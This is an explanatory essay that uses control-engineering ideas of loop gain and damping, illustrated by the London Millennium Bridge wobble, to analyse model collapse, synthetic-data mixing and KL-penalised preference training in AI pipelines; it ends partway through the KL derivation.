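# Loop gain and damping in AI systems trained on AI output

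## Loop gain and damping, and where a training pipeline feeds on itself

Developers increasingly train large AI models on text, ratings of text, computer code and research results that earlier models produced. Errors and improvements in one model can therefore pass to its successor. Control engineers call this kind of arrangement a feedback loop, and for most purposes they can describe it by its loop gain and damping. Loop gain (G) is the factor by which a small disturbance grows or shrinks in one trip round the loop, and damping is whatever removes part of the disturbance on the way. Disturbances die out when G is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. A footbridge in London is a useful first example, because engineers worked out what had pushed it past G = 1.

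### The Millennium Bridge

The Millennium Bridge, a shallow suspension bridge for pedestrians, opened over the Thames on 10 June 2000. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith of Arup, the engineering firm that designed the bridge, reports that up to 100,000 people crossed that day, as many as 2,000 at one time. The deck swung from side to side under the larger groups, and the swinging died down when people left or stood still. The deck moved up to about 100 mm in each direction, according to Arup's *The Millennium Bridge*. The bridge closed on 12 June.

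Its sideways frequencies were much like those of other footbridges, but the designers had no measurement of how people push on a deck that is already moving. Arup therefore put crowds on the bridge, starting with 100 people in July 2000, recorded the deck's motion with accelerometers and calculated the force from it. The average sideways force per walker was proportional to the deck's sideways velocity: F = kV. A damper, such as a car's shock absorber, pushes against the velocity and takes energy out of the motion, but the walkers pushed in the same direction as the velocity and added energy. Engineers call this negative damping, and wind produced it on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940.

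The critical size of the crowd follows by subtraction. A bridge swaying in a given pattern, or mode, has a damping coefficient of 4πcfM. Here c is the damping ratio (the bridge's damping as a fraction of the amount that would stop it oscillating at all), f is the frequency of the mode, and M is its modal mass, roughly the mass that takes part in the motion. Each walker cancels µk of this, where µ allows for the fact that people near the middle of a span move more than people near its ends; for a sine-shaped mode µ is 0.5. The total reaches zero when the number of walkers is

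N = 4πcfM / (µk)

Low and Burnton's *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation* derives this form from Arup's main paper on the case, *The London Millennium Footbridge* by Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), and proposes k = 300 newton-seconds per metre for all frequencies up to about 1.3 Hz.

The formula does not include the size of the sway. Low and Burnton explain that doubling the amplitude quadruples both the energy that damping removes and the energy that the walkers put in, so the ratio between them does not change. Whether the sway grows depends on crowd size, and the change is abrupt. In *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*, Newland describes a test on the north span before any damping was added. As the organisers increased the number of walkers in steps, the deck's acceleration rose slowly until 166 people were walking, then jumped so sharply that the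 test had to stop. The span had room for perhaps 700. Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith concluded that a bridge's stability under a smaller crowd does not predict how it will behave at the critical crowd size.

The formula also works tolerably well for Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge. In *Characterisation of crowd lateral dynamic forcing from full-scale measurements*, White, Alexander and colleagues (2020) report that one of its sideways modes has a frequency of 0.524 Hz, a damping ratio of 0.58% and a modal mass of 691.9 tonnes. With µ = 0.5 and k = 300, those figures give a critical number of about 176 people (an illustrative calculation), while White and colleagues put the actual onset at 150. They also measured negative damping at low amplitudes and found no evidence of a minimum sway below which it stops. Low and Burnton had reported that in the London tests the instability sometimes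 began only after a trigger, possibly a gust of wind, when the crowd had already passed the critical number. The two observations may be compatible, since a disturbance that starts near zero takes a while to become noticeable.

Arup considered stiffening the bridge but rejected the idea. The least favourable mode would have needed three times its frequency, which requires nine times the stiffness in theory and more than ten times in practice. The firm instead added damping with 37 viscous dampers, which turn motion into heat by forcing fluid through a piston, and more than 50 tuned masses that swing against the deck. Damping had been 1% of critical or less in most modes, and Newland gives a target of 15% to 20% for the sideways modes. On 30 January 2002, some 2,000 people walked across three times at different speeds, and the acceleration was typically under a sixth of the agreed limit.

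For years the popular explanation was that the crowd had fallen into step, and Arup's engineers thought so too. In their account, a chance correlation of footsteps moves the deck a little, people find it more comfortable to walk in time with the deck, and their forces then add up. The Nobel laureate Brian Josephson rejected this four days after the opening. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) quotes his view that people trying to keep their balance were adding to whatever sway was already there, and cites several later papers that also cast doubt on lock-step. An earlier model by the mathematician Igor Belykh's group, in *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016), still required lock-step for large sway. Science News, in *Why the wiggle in a crowd's walk can put a wobble*, reported that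 in the group's simulations the wobble began just before the walkers fell into step.

By 2021 Belykh and colleagues were arguing that pedestrians step in time because the bridge sways. When two people with mirror-image gaits put their feet down at the same moment, their sideways forces cancel. If the deck then shifts to the left, one person's leg comes closer to vertical and the other's leans further, so the forces no longer cancel. The remaining force points, on average, the way the deck is moving. Belykh and colleagues simulated three kinds of walker, one of which could not adjust the timing of its steps, and added up to 275 of them one by one. For all three kinds, large sway began when the number of walkers, N, reached about −c₀/σ, where c₀ is the bridge's own damping and σ is the average (negative) damping per pedestrian. This is a more general form of Arup's threshold.

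Their case relies heavily on simulation, and they acknowledge that experiments have not settled how people place their feet on a moving floor. Evidence from real bridges tends to support them. Of about 30 bridges with the same trouble, hardly any yielded evidence of synchronised steps, and the best study found that no more than 20% of walkers were in time with the deck. There is a threshold under either explanation, because both involve a force that grows with the motion. The explanation without synchronised steps matters for AI because it doesn't require coordination. Thousands of training examples that tilt a model slightly in the same direction could act as the walkers did, even if they have nothing else in common and none looks wrong by itself.

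### A disturbance that comes back each round

Training happens in steps, so an equation in steps suits it better than one for a swaying deck. Call a complete cycle, in which a model's output helps to train or build its successor, a round. Let d(t) be the size of a disturbance after round t, and let e be the new error that every round adds. Then

d(t+1) = G·d(t) + e

Starting from zero, the disturbance is e after one round, e + Ge after two, and e + Ge + G²e after three. When G is below one, the disturbance converges to e/(1−G), which is 2e at G = 0.5, 10e at G = 0.9 and 100e at G = 0.99. At G = 1 (unity gain), old error never fades and the disturbance grows by e every round. Above one, it grows by a larger amount each round.

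A stable loop can still accumulate a large error. At G = 0.99, the total error eventually levels off at a hundred times the error e that each round introduces, but this takes a long time. After ten rounds, the total is about 9.6e if G is 0.99 and about 10.5e if G is 1.01 (these figures, like all the toy numbers that follow, are illustrative). If the measurements are slightly noisy, ten rounds are not enough to tell which loop will level off and which will keep growing.

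The same scheme applies to the bridge if one sideways swing counts as a round. The case study by Chris Ulrich at Penn State gives an original damping ratio of roughly 0.5%, so each swing of the empty bridge is about 0.97 times the size of the last. Walkers cancel damping in proportion to their number, so G is about 0.98 at half the critical crowd, exactly 1 at the critical crowd and about 1.03 at twice that. At a gain of 1.03, the sway doubles every 22 swings, which takes under half a minute at 1 Hz. A damping ratio of 20% lowers G for the empty bridge to about 0.28.

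If a round multiplies an error by a factor a, and a check then removes a fraction s of it, the loop gain is G = a(1−s). With a = 1.2, a check that catches a quarter of the error gives G = 0.9, so the error shrinks, while one that catches a tenth gives G = 1.08, so it grows. The error stays the same size when s = 1 − 1/a, here about 17%. Damping is negative when the check adds to the error, which makes s less than zero.

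Engineering textbooks use "loop gain" a little differently. IEEE's *Feedback loop* defines it as the product of all the gains around the closed path at a given frequency. In a thermostat or an autopilot, where the returned signal opposes the error, a high loop gain is desirable because it means strong correction. In training loops, G is the net factor after all correction, so a low value is better where errors are concerned.

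### Saturation and delay

On opening day the bridge's sway was limited because, beyond a certain point, people had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades, so the force from the crowd stopped rising. Engineers call this saturation, a fall in gain as the disturbance grows. In simulations by Belykh and colleagues, walkers with fixed timing produced an unrealistic, unbounded sway, while the two kinds of walkers that adapted their steps produced a sway that leveled off.

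Saturation stops a disturbance from growing but does not shrink it. Suppose the gain falls with the size of the disturbance as G(d) = G₀/(1 + d/K), where K sets the scale at which the fall begins. With G₀ = 1.5 and no new error, the disturbance grows until d = K/2, where the gain is exactly one, and stays there. The 100 mm of sway was a saturated state. An AI loop may likewise stop getting worse at a level that nobody would have accepted in advance.

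Delay can make a loop unstable even when its correction is in the right direction. According to IEEE, a loop oscillates if the timing shifts around it add up to 180 degrees, or half a cycle, while the gain is still above one. A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the direction it was meant to oppose. Suppose a reviewer measures the disturbance d each round and subtracts h times the measured value. With a fresh measurement, d(t+1) = (1−h)·d(t), and h = 1 removes the disturbance at once. If the measurement is one round old, d(t+1) = d(t) − h·d(t−1), and h = 1 produces an oscillation that never dies out. At h = 1.2 the oscillation grows by about 10% a round, although the same h works well with a fresh measurement. Something like this can happen whenever developers discover a fault in a model after its output has gone into the next model's training set.

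### A training pipeline and its five returns

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Fine-tuning repeats this procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers.

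In preference training, people or other models compare two answers and choose the better one. In the most common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these choices to train a reward model that predicts which answer people would prefer, then adjust the main model towards answers with high predicted scores. Direct preference optimization trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) lists both among the dominant techniques for aligning models during training.

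Two further steps connect one model to another. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model, usually to get a cheaper model with much of the teacher's ability. In AI-assisted research, models write code, run experiments and suggest changes that go into the design of the next model.

Several of these stages use a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x,

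KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Say a reference model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and a newly trained model gives each 0.5. The divergence of the new model from the reference is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Swapping the two models gives about 0.37, so the measure is not a distance in the everyday sense. A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the training reward, which discourages the model from drifting from the reference unless the reward for doing so is large enough.

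Output returns as input at five places in this pipeline.

| Loop | What comes back | What a disturbance looks like | Main damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Text from a model enters the pretraining or fine-tuning set of a later one | Rare words, facts or styles go missing | Fresh human data |
| Learned reward | Scores from a reward model steer the model whose answers supply its comparisons | The reward model overrates some feature, such as length | KL penalty |
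| Self-grading | A model's verdicts on its own answers select its next training data | A bias in judgement | Independent checks |
| Distillation | A teacher's outputs train a student, which may teach in turn | A trait of the teacher appears in the student | Regularization |
| Research | Code and experiments from AI systems shape their successor | A gain in research ability | Diminishing returns |

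Human review can act on any of these loops. The loops share parts, so a disturbance may leave one and re-enter through another, which makes it harder to tell whether the combined gain can exceed 1.

### Errors and capability

In the first four rows of the table, the returning quantity is an error or an unwanted trait. A gain above one is a malfunction in these cases, because each model is further from what its developers intended than the last, until something saturates. The best-studied example is model collapse, a loss of variety. Developers have good reason to add damping in all four cases.

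In the research loop, a gain below one multiplies the effect of human effort. Let e be the improvement per round that comes from outside the loop, from human researchers and new computing hardware. At G = 0.5, total improvement settles at 2e per round, so progress continues at twice the speed that outside effort alone would support. At G = 0.9, it settles at 10e. Only with a gain above one would each round deliver more than the last without growth in outside inputs, which is self-sustaining acceleration. A large speed-up from AI therefore doesn't prove that the gain has passed one. The damping in this loop comes from ideas getting harder to find and experiments taking time, rather than from anything added on purpose.

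G measures change per round, so progress can speed up in calendar time while the gain per round stays the same, for example if a round that once took a year comes to take six months.

### Where the analogy is weak

Arup could measure the deck's movement as a single number with an accelerometer, but a model has no single displacement. It has billions of parameters and an open-ended range of behaviour, so a researcher who wants a value for d must first choose what to measure, such as the diversity of the text, the rate of some kind of wrong answer, or the strength of a preference. Different choices can give different gains for the same pair of models.

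Bridges have a mild version of this problem, because each mode has its own frequency, damping and critical crowd. When crowds returning from a balloon festival made the Clifton bridge sway, two sideways modes started growing at the same time, and neither matched the average walking frequency. Bridge designers know to check every mode, but nobody has a complete list of the modes of a language model. If one trait has a gain of 0.5 and another has a gain of 1.05, the average is about 0.78, well below 1, yet after 50 rounds the second trait is more than eleven times its original size. An evaluation that averages over many behaviours could miss that growth.

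Each swing of the deck also resembles the one before it, which is why a single value of k served for the whole structure. Rounds of AI development do not repeat in that way, and neither G nor e stays constant across them. One successor may differ from its predecessor mainly in its training data, the next in its size, and a third in its training method. Developers also inspect each model and redesign the process between rounds, often because they noticed a fault. That intervention is a form of damping, perhaps the largest, and the recursion with a fixed G leaves it out.

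The term "damping" is also used loosely. In bridge engineering, a damper resists velocity, while stiffness pulls a structure back towards a fixed position. A KL penalty acts like stiffness because it pulls a model towards a reference. The two look alike in a recursion that counts only what survives each round, but they can differ when the reference moves. If developers use each new model as the reference for the next, the penalty slows the drift in each round but doesn't bring the model back to where it began.

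Stability is a narrower property than safety. Bajcsy and Fisac, who apply control theory to the loop between an AI system and its users, define safety as the continued satisfaction of people's critical needs at all times. In their example, a car heading for stopped traffic breaks no rule by accelerating, but doing so can make a later collision unavoidable. A training loop with G = 0.9 and a large e can settle beyond a safety limit, while one with G = 1.01 may need dozens of rounds to reach it. The gain describes the direction and pace of change, but the safety limit has to be defined separately.

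## Training on the model's own output, with fresh human data as damping

The synthetic-data loop is the simplest of the five, and its characteristic failure is model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe two stages of collapse. Models first lose the rare cases in the original data, and later their output has little variety and little resemblance to that data.

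### One round, step by step

In each round the developer samples text from the current model, mixes it with text by people, and trains a successor on the mixture.

A sample can miss rare things by chance. Ten rolls of a fair die have about a 16% chance of containing no 2. If somebody then reweights the die to match those rolls, as in an example from *RAG Collapse* (2026), it will never show a 2 again. A fact that a model mentions in one document out of a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 documents, but less than a 0.01% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000.

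Sampling also shifts the frequencies of the outcomes it keeps. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, calculate this effect for a successor that copies the frequencies in its sample exactly. They measure diversity as the chance that two random draws differ, and find that a round with N samples removes, on average, 1/N of the remaining diversity. With 1,000 samples a round, half the diversity would be gone after about 700 rounds. Eventually only one outcome is left, and Shumailov and colleagues show that each outcome's chance of being the one left equals its original probability.

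Retraining brings further errors, because the network may be too small to represent the data or the training procedure may miss the best fit. Some of these errors are new in each round and are part of e. Others magnify an existing error, as a low sampling temperature does. Developers often generate text at a temperature T below 1, which means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so that likely words become likelier. Suppose people use two phrasings equally often, and a model gives one of them a probability of 0.51. At T = 0.83 the model writes that phrasing about 51.2% of the time, so the error grows from 1 percentage point to 1.2. Near an even split, the magnification m is 1/T.

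Mixing shrinks the error again. The human text does not share the model's imbalance, so if people wrote a share h of the training set, the imbalance in the mixture is (1−h) times the one in the model's own text. The loop gain is the product of the two effects:

G = (1−h)·m

The loop is stable when the human share h is greater than 1 − 1/m. That threshold is about 17% for m = 1.2, 33% for m = 1.5, and 50% for m = 2. These and the other numbers here are illustrative. At m = 1.2, a human share of 10% gives G = 1.08, and an error doubles in about nine rounds. A share of 20% gives G = 0.96, so the loop is stable, but the error levels off at 25 times what each round adds.

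Above the threshold, growth can level off. In the two-phrasings example with h = 10%, the magnification weakens as one phrasing takes over, and the split settles near 85 to 15. Human data also restores what sampling has lost. If the human data mentions a missing fact at its normal rate, and the model copies frequencies faithfully, a 10% share of human data brings the fact back to about half its normal frequency in seven rounds.

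### A perfect copy is no improvement

The special case m = 1, a successor that copies without magnifying anything, matters for claims that models can improve by training on themselves. Zenil and colleagues start from the standard training loss. If a successor R trains on unlimited samples from a model Q, its expected loss is

H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

where H(Q), the entropy of Q, does not depend on R. The loss is lowest when R = Q, so the best possible outcome of pure self-imitation is the same model again. A successor can differ from Q because of sampling noise or imperfect training, but nothing in the loss makes the difference an improvement. In terms of loop gain, m = 1 and h = 0 put the loop exactly at unity gain.

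A constant human share h reduces G to 1−h. Zenil and colleagues also show that the error can still go to zero if the share shrinks over time. The fraction of the original error left after each round is the product of all the (1−h) factors so far, which goes to zero whenever the human shares add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite sum, and a tenth of the error remains after nine rounds. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite and half of the error remains permanently. With finite samples, they also require the number of human items per round to keep growing.

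This result is encouraging for developers whose human text grows more slowly than their synthetic text, but it depends on m = 1. If m is 1.2, the shrinking share of human text eventually falls below 17%, and the error then grows.

### Bertrand's theorem

A real model has many parameters, and m could differ for every direction in which they can move. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, handle this by bounding the worst direction. They let λ be the number of synthetic items per real item, so h = 1/(1+λ), and let θ* be the parameters of the best model in its class, trained on unlimited real data. Three other quantities enter:

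- ε is the Wasserstein distance between that best model and the real data, roughly how far one would have to move probability to turn one into the other.
- α is a lower bound on how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves downward around θ*.
- L limits how fast the curvature of the log-likelihood changes from one data point to another.

Theorem 1 states that if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

then the largest factor by which one round of retraining can multiply a small displacement from θ* is at most

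λ(α + εL) / (α − λ(α + εL)) < 1

and there is some distance δ such that, if the first model lies within δ of θ*, the later models converge to θ*, with the error shrinking at a rate no worse than that factor. (The paper's conclusion prints the condition with 1 in place of 1/2, but the factor is below one only under the stricter version.)

A good first model and enough real data are therefore sufficient for stability. Even if the model class fits the data perfectly, so that ε = 0, the guarantee requires λ < 1/2, or a human share above two thirds. At a human share of 80%, it bounds the gain at 1/3. A direct calculation for the perfect case gives a simpler result. Near θ*, real data pulls the successor towards θ* and synthetic data pulls it towards the previous model with λ times the force, so λ/(1+λ) of the old displacement remains. That fraction equals 1−h, which is 0.2 at a human share of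 80% and below one for any nonzero human share.

The condition is sufficient, but Bertrand and colleagues say they do not know whether anything like it is necessary. They do know that λ cannot be infinite, because when a bell curve is refitted repeatedly to a fixed number of its own samples and nothing else, its spread shrinks towards zero, more slowly for larger samples. Their second theorem covers finite data and bounds the total error by the new error per round times 1 + ρ + ρ² and so on, where ρ is a factor below one. Error accumulates in the same way as in the simple recursion, which gave e/(1−G), except that the bound also grows slowly, as a logarithm of the number of rounds.

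Experiments tested the theory on image generators, using one data set of 50,000 small photographs and another of 70,000 faces. Each round kept all the real images and added generated ones, with λ as the ratio of generated to real. Training only on generated images diverged in every case. With EDM, a strong image model, the loop was stable on the photographs up to λ = 1, but on the faces only for λ below about 0.5. The face result does not confirm the 1/2 in the theorem, because ε, L and α are unknown for these models and the photographs tolerated twice as much generated data.

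The real images were the same in every round, which suggests that human data does not have to be new to provide damping. An earlier study of image models reached a different conclusion. According to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), that study found that loops that retained or mixed in real data avoided collapse only when the human fraction was large enough.

### Collapse in language models

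In the best-known experiment on text, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then had the model predict the next 64 tokens after every 64-token block in the training set, which produced an artificial data set of the same size for the next generation. Every generation started again from a pretrained model, and they ran each experiment five times.

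Fine-tuning on real text reduced perplexity, which is lower when a model finds real text less surprising, from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, the models still learned part of the task, but the paper reports a loss in performance of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Performance degraded only slightly in a second version that kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation. By the formula, a 10% human share is enough to keep the loop stable when m is below about 1.11, but nine or so generations are too few to show whether the loop was stable or diverging slowly. Restarting each generation from a pretrained model also adds damping, because it limits how far any generation can drift.

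Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled passage about architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. To test whether repetition caused the problem, the researchers penalised repeated phrases, and perplexity doubled compared with the original run.

Their theory allows a mixture of newly generated, previous and original data, then sets the last two shares to zero, which leaves no human data. Collapse is inevitable in that setting, but a developer would have to discard every human document to be in it. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed a misprint in the article that had set the wrong share to zero.

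### Replacing data or keeping it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that developers do not usually discard their old data. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The researchers compared two policies, one that replaces the training set with new synthetic text in every round and one that adds the new text to everything collected before.

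They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Replacement raised test error at every model size and at both sampling temperatures, 0.3 and 1.0. The error rose faster at 0.3, as expected from the argument about m. Under accumulation, it stayed level or fell. Because accumulated training sets are larger, they also ran a version in which the purely synthetic set grew at the same pace. Test error still rose in that version, though more slowly. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data was synthetic too. This hardly matters for the mechanism, because the damping comes from a source that the models in training cannot alter.

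Their calculation for linear models explains the difference. If each round replaces the data, the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If synthetic data accumulates without the original data, the error grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If the original data is kept as well, round i adds error in proportion to 1/i², so the total never exceeds 1.65 times the first round's contribution.

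If the model copies faithfully and data accumulate, the loop gain G stays at one because nothing pulls the data set back towards the original. The error e added each round shrinks, because each new batch is a smaller part of the whole and its noise moves the average less. If retraining magnifies errors, accumulation only slows their growth. At m = 1.2, an early error would grow less than threefold in 100 rounds, compared with more than 80 million times if each new batch replaced the old data and growth did not saturate.

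Something similar may have happened in their image experiment. They trained image models called variational autoencoders on 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the test error rose slowly even with accumulation. The generated faces still varied by gender but lost details such as glasses. By contrast, the error of a model that generates molecular shapes stayed roughly constant over eight rounds of accumulation.

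### One per cent of synthetic data

The strongest claim against mixing comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, who report that as little as 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Their proof concerns linear regression, in which a model learns a straight-line rule from examples, and the synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong rule. With plenty of data, the usual sources of error vanish and a term remains that is roughly

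p²·D

where p is the synthetic share and D measures the distance between the wrong rule and the right one. More data of the same mixture does not reduce it, and neither does giving synthetic examples less weight, unless their effective share goes to zero.

But the floor scales with p², so at p = 1% it is a ten-thousandth of the error that purely synthetic data would leave. It eventually limits a model that would otherwise keep improving, which is much milder than the word "collapse" suggests. The proof also has no loop, since it covers a single mixture of two fixed sources. In the recursion, the result sets the size of e and doesn't affect G.

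Using a simplified stand-in for neural networks, Dohmatob and colleagues found that once the synthetic data was noticeably wrong, it harmed larger models more. This trend can reverse beyond the interpolation threshold, where a model has as many parameters as training examples, although size never removes the problem completely. They report supporting experiments on small image classifiers and on GPT-2 models trained on children's stories. The threshold can be extremely high for very large data sets, so a developer who scales up a model may see the damage grow for a long time before it shrinks.

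Gerstgrasser and Dohmatob seem to contradict each other, mainly because they use "collapse" for different things. Gerstgrasser means an error that grows round after round, and Dohmatob means an error that stops falling as data increases. Both findings can be true of one system. According to a later paper by the independent researcher Sai Adapala, *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), by Schaeffer and colleagues, found several conflicting definitions in the literature and traced the most catastrophic predictions to unrealistic assumptions, such as the deletion of all real data.

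### What work in 2026 has changed

Some of the fast collapse in language models may have come from the sampling software. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, had models of 1 to 4 billion parameters continue 4,200 Wikipedia openings. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of each base model on 2,100 of the results and repeated the process for three generations, measuring the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique. In StableLM-2-1.6B, this fraction fell from 0.98 to 0.15. When they changed one line of the script so that the random seed (the number that starts the random number generator) differed between generations, the fraction ended at 0.95.

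vLLM, the software they used, draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to draw. When a developer sets one seed for a whole batch, every text in the batch gets the same draws. A token with a probability of 10% and a lucky draw of 0.05 then turns up in about 64% of the texts (by their formula). Fine-tuning makes that token more probable, and if the next generation uses the same seed, the same token is lucky again. Within three generations a single phrase appeared in 99% to 100% of the texts from the worst-affected chains.

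Liu and Han compare using the same seed for every text to the soldiers whose marching in step brought down the Broughton suspension bridge in 1831. The Millennium Bridge, by contrast, swayed without people needing to walk in step. When every text had its own seed, the fast loss of variety disappeared in all seven models that had shown it. Slower, uncoordinated drift remained in five of the eight models tested. The other three became incoherent within three generations, though their output still scored as diverse.

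They also come close to measuring a loop gain. In a run where only 30% of the texts shared the repeated seed, one phrase spread through those texts. Once it made up about 15% of the training pool, texts with independent seeds reproduced it at half to three quarters of that rate. Without the shared seed, G for this phrase was therefore about 0.5 to 0.75, and a phrase like that would die out by itself.

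It is unclear how much older work this affects. Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in one peer-reviewed collapse study, but they did not check other studies. In one data set released with that study, three quarters of the rows were near-complete sets of copies. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which makes no random draws, so a repeated seed cannot easily explain their result. Most of Liu and Han's comparisons rest on a single chain of generations per setting.

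Theoretical estimates of how much human data is enough have risen. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model with n possible outputs, a sampling temperature and a fixed ratio of human to synthetic data. An earlier analysis compared distributions by Euclidean distance, which is small when n is large even for two distributions with no outputs in common. Marchi and colleagues use a measure without this fault. To keep the error shrinking as 1/n, they need a human-to-synthetic ratio that grows slightly faster than n to the power 2.5, rather than the n suggested by the old measure.

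This condition is also sufficient, and apparently very loose. If the rarest output has a probability of 1%, the temperature is 1 and training error is negligible, it requires about 20,000 human items for every synthetic one (an illustrative calculation). But in the paper's equation, the temperature term cancels at T = 1, and the remaining terms pull the model to the human distribution at any positive ratio of human to synthetic data. The smallest workable ratio is unknown, and it probably depends more on m than on n.

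The practical advice has changed little. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives continuing to train on human data as the standard remedy, and warns that a model is more fragile when its synthetic text comes from a few sources rather than many.

### Selection

A developer can also discard bad synthetic text before training on it. If a filter removes a fraction s of the error in the synthetic part, the gain G becomes (1−h)(1−s)·m. With m = 1.2 and a human share of 10%, removing about 8% of that error is enough to bring G below one. If the surviving texts are better than the model's typical output, training on them makes the next model better than the last one instead of worse.

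*The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (Adapala, 2025) reports such a reversal. Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, summarised scientific articles over five generations. In each generation it wrote 100 summaries and was then trained on all of them, a random subset, or only those that passed a quality filter based on ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a reference summary. According to the abstract, performance improved by 6.6% with the filter but fell by 3.5% without it and by 4.2% with random selection.

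The 6.6% improvement is measured from 0.1638, the filtered model's score after a dip in the first round. After five generations, the filtered model scored 0.1746, the same as the base model. The losses in the other two groups are measured from the base model. Against that baseline, the filter prevented a loss of about 3.5% but produced no gain on this measure. Two other automatic scores rose slightly above the base model's, by 0.35% and 2.3%.

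The results also call for caution because the test set had only 50 articles, the experiment ran three times on a single task, and the filter used the same score as the headline result. As printed, the filter's rule accepts a summary below the threshold with a probability of one minus the model's recent average score. With scores around 0.17, that probability is more than 80%, although the paper calls it small. If the code followed this rule, the filter rejected few of the summaries below the threshold. Two human raters, who did not know which summary came from which group, preferred the filtered model, scoring it 4.5 against 3.8 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but they rated only 30 summaries.

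The study is still evidence that selection can hold a loop steady for five rounds. It doesn't contradict the argument that self-imitation doesn't push a model toward improvement, because ROUGE-L brings in outside information, presumably from abstracts that the articles' authors wrote. Adapala's other experiment shows the role of outside information more clearly. A simple classifier of handwritten digits fell from 90% to 57% accuracy in ten rounds of training on its own labels, while a version that could look up known correct labels ended at 94.6%.

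Zenil and colleagues give other examples of such outside criteria, including the rules of chess, a proof checker and the measured running time of a program. In each case nearly all the data can be synthetic, because the model cannot influence what counts as success. A filter based on the model's own judgement lacks this property and creates another feedback loop.

### Finding the human text

The formula requires h, which a developer who collects text from the web does not know. Bertrand and colleagues noted in 2023 that web-scale data sets already contained generated material, but they did not say how much. Any estimate for new web text relies on a detector and depends heavily on its error rates. Suppose a detector flags 45% of a sample of new pages. If it catches 80% of machine-written text and wrongly flags 10% of human text, the machine share is 50%. If it catches only 60%, with the same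 rate of false flags, the machine share is 70%. Deleting the flagged pages would leave a human share of 82% in the first case and 49% in the second. At m = 1.2, training is stable in both cases, but only the first could satisfy Bertrand's condition.

*SynthSentry* (2026) reviews the experimental studies of collapse and finds that none provides a procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection contains synthetic text. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes detection as a remedy. Its collapse experiments used models of 117 and 360 million parameters over ten rounds, on 36,718 documents from Wikipedia's better articles. Researchers running such an experiment know which text they generated and can check a detector against it, but nobody has that information for the open web. Much of the machine text there also comes from other companies' models,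 whose errors may or may not match those of the model in training.

Developers can still identify some human data by its date or source. Text written before language models were widely used is human, and so is text that developers collect directly from people, provided those people did not use a model to write it. Shumailov and colleagues therefore expect companies that crawled the web early to have an advantage. They suggest that developers share information about which text their models produced, because it is otherwise unclear how anyone could track it at scale.

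## Optimizing against a learned reward, with the KL penalty as damping

Human text damps the synthetic-data loop because the model in training cannot change it. Preference training has less outside influence, because people compare only a limited number of answers and the reward model has to generalize from them. If the reward model scores some kind of answer too highly, the main model produces more such answers, which fill the next set of comparisons. The usual damping is a KL penalty.

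### From comparisons to an optimum

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry rule. If R is the score, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Training adjusts R until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88%. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero.

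Let q(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, p(y) the probability under the new model, and r(y) the reward. Training maximizes

Σ p(y)·r(y) − β·KL(p‖q)

where β is the price, in reward, of one unit of divergence (one nat, if the logarithms are natural). To find the best p, define

p*(y) = q(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

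β·log Z − β·KL(p‖p*)

The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero when p = p* and negative otherwise. The optimum is therefore p*, the reference distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled to sum to 1. If two answers are equally likely under the reference distribution and one has a reward one point higher, the optimum makes it 1.65 times as likely as the other at β = 2, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1.

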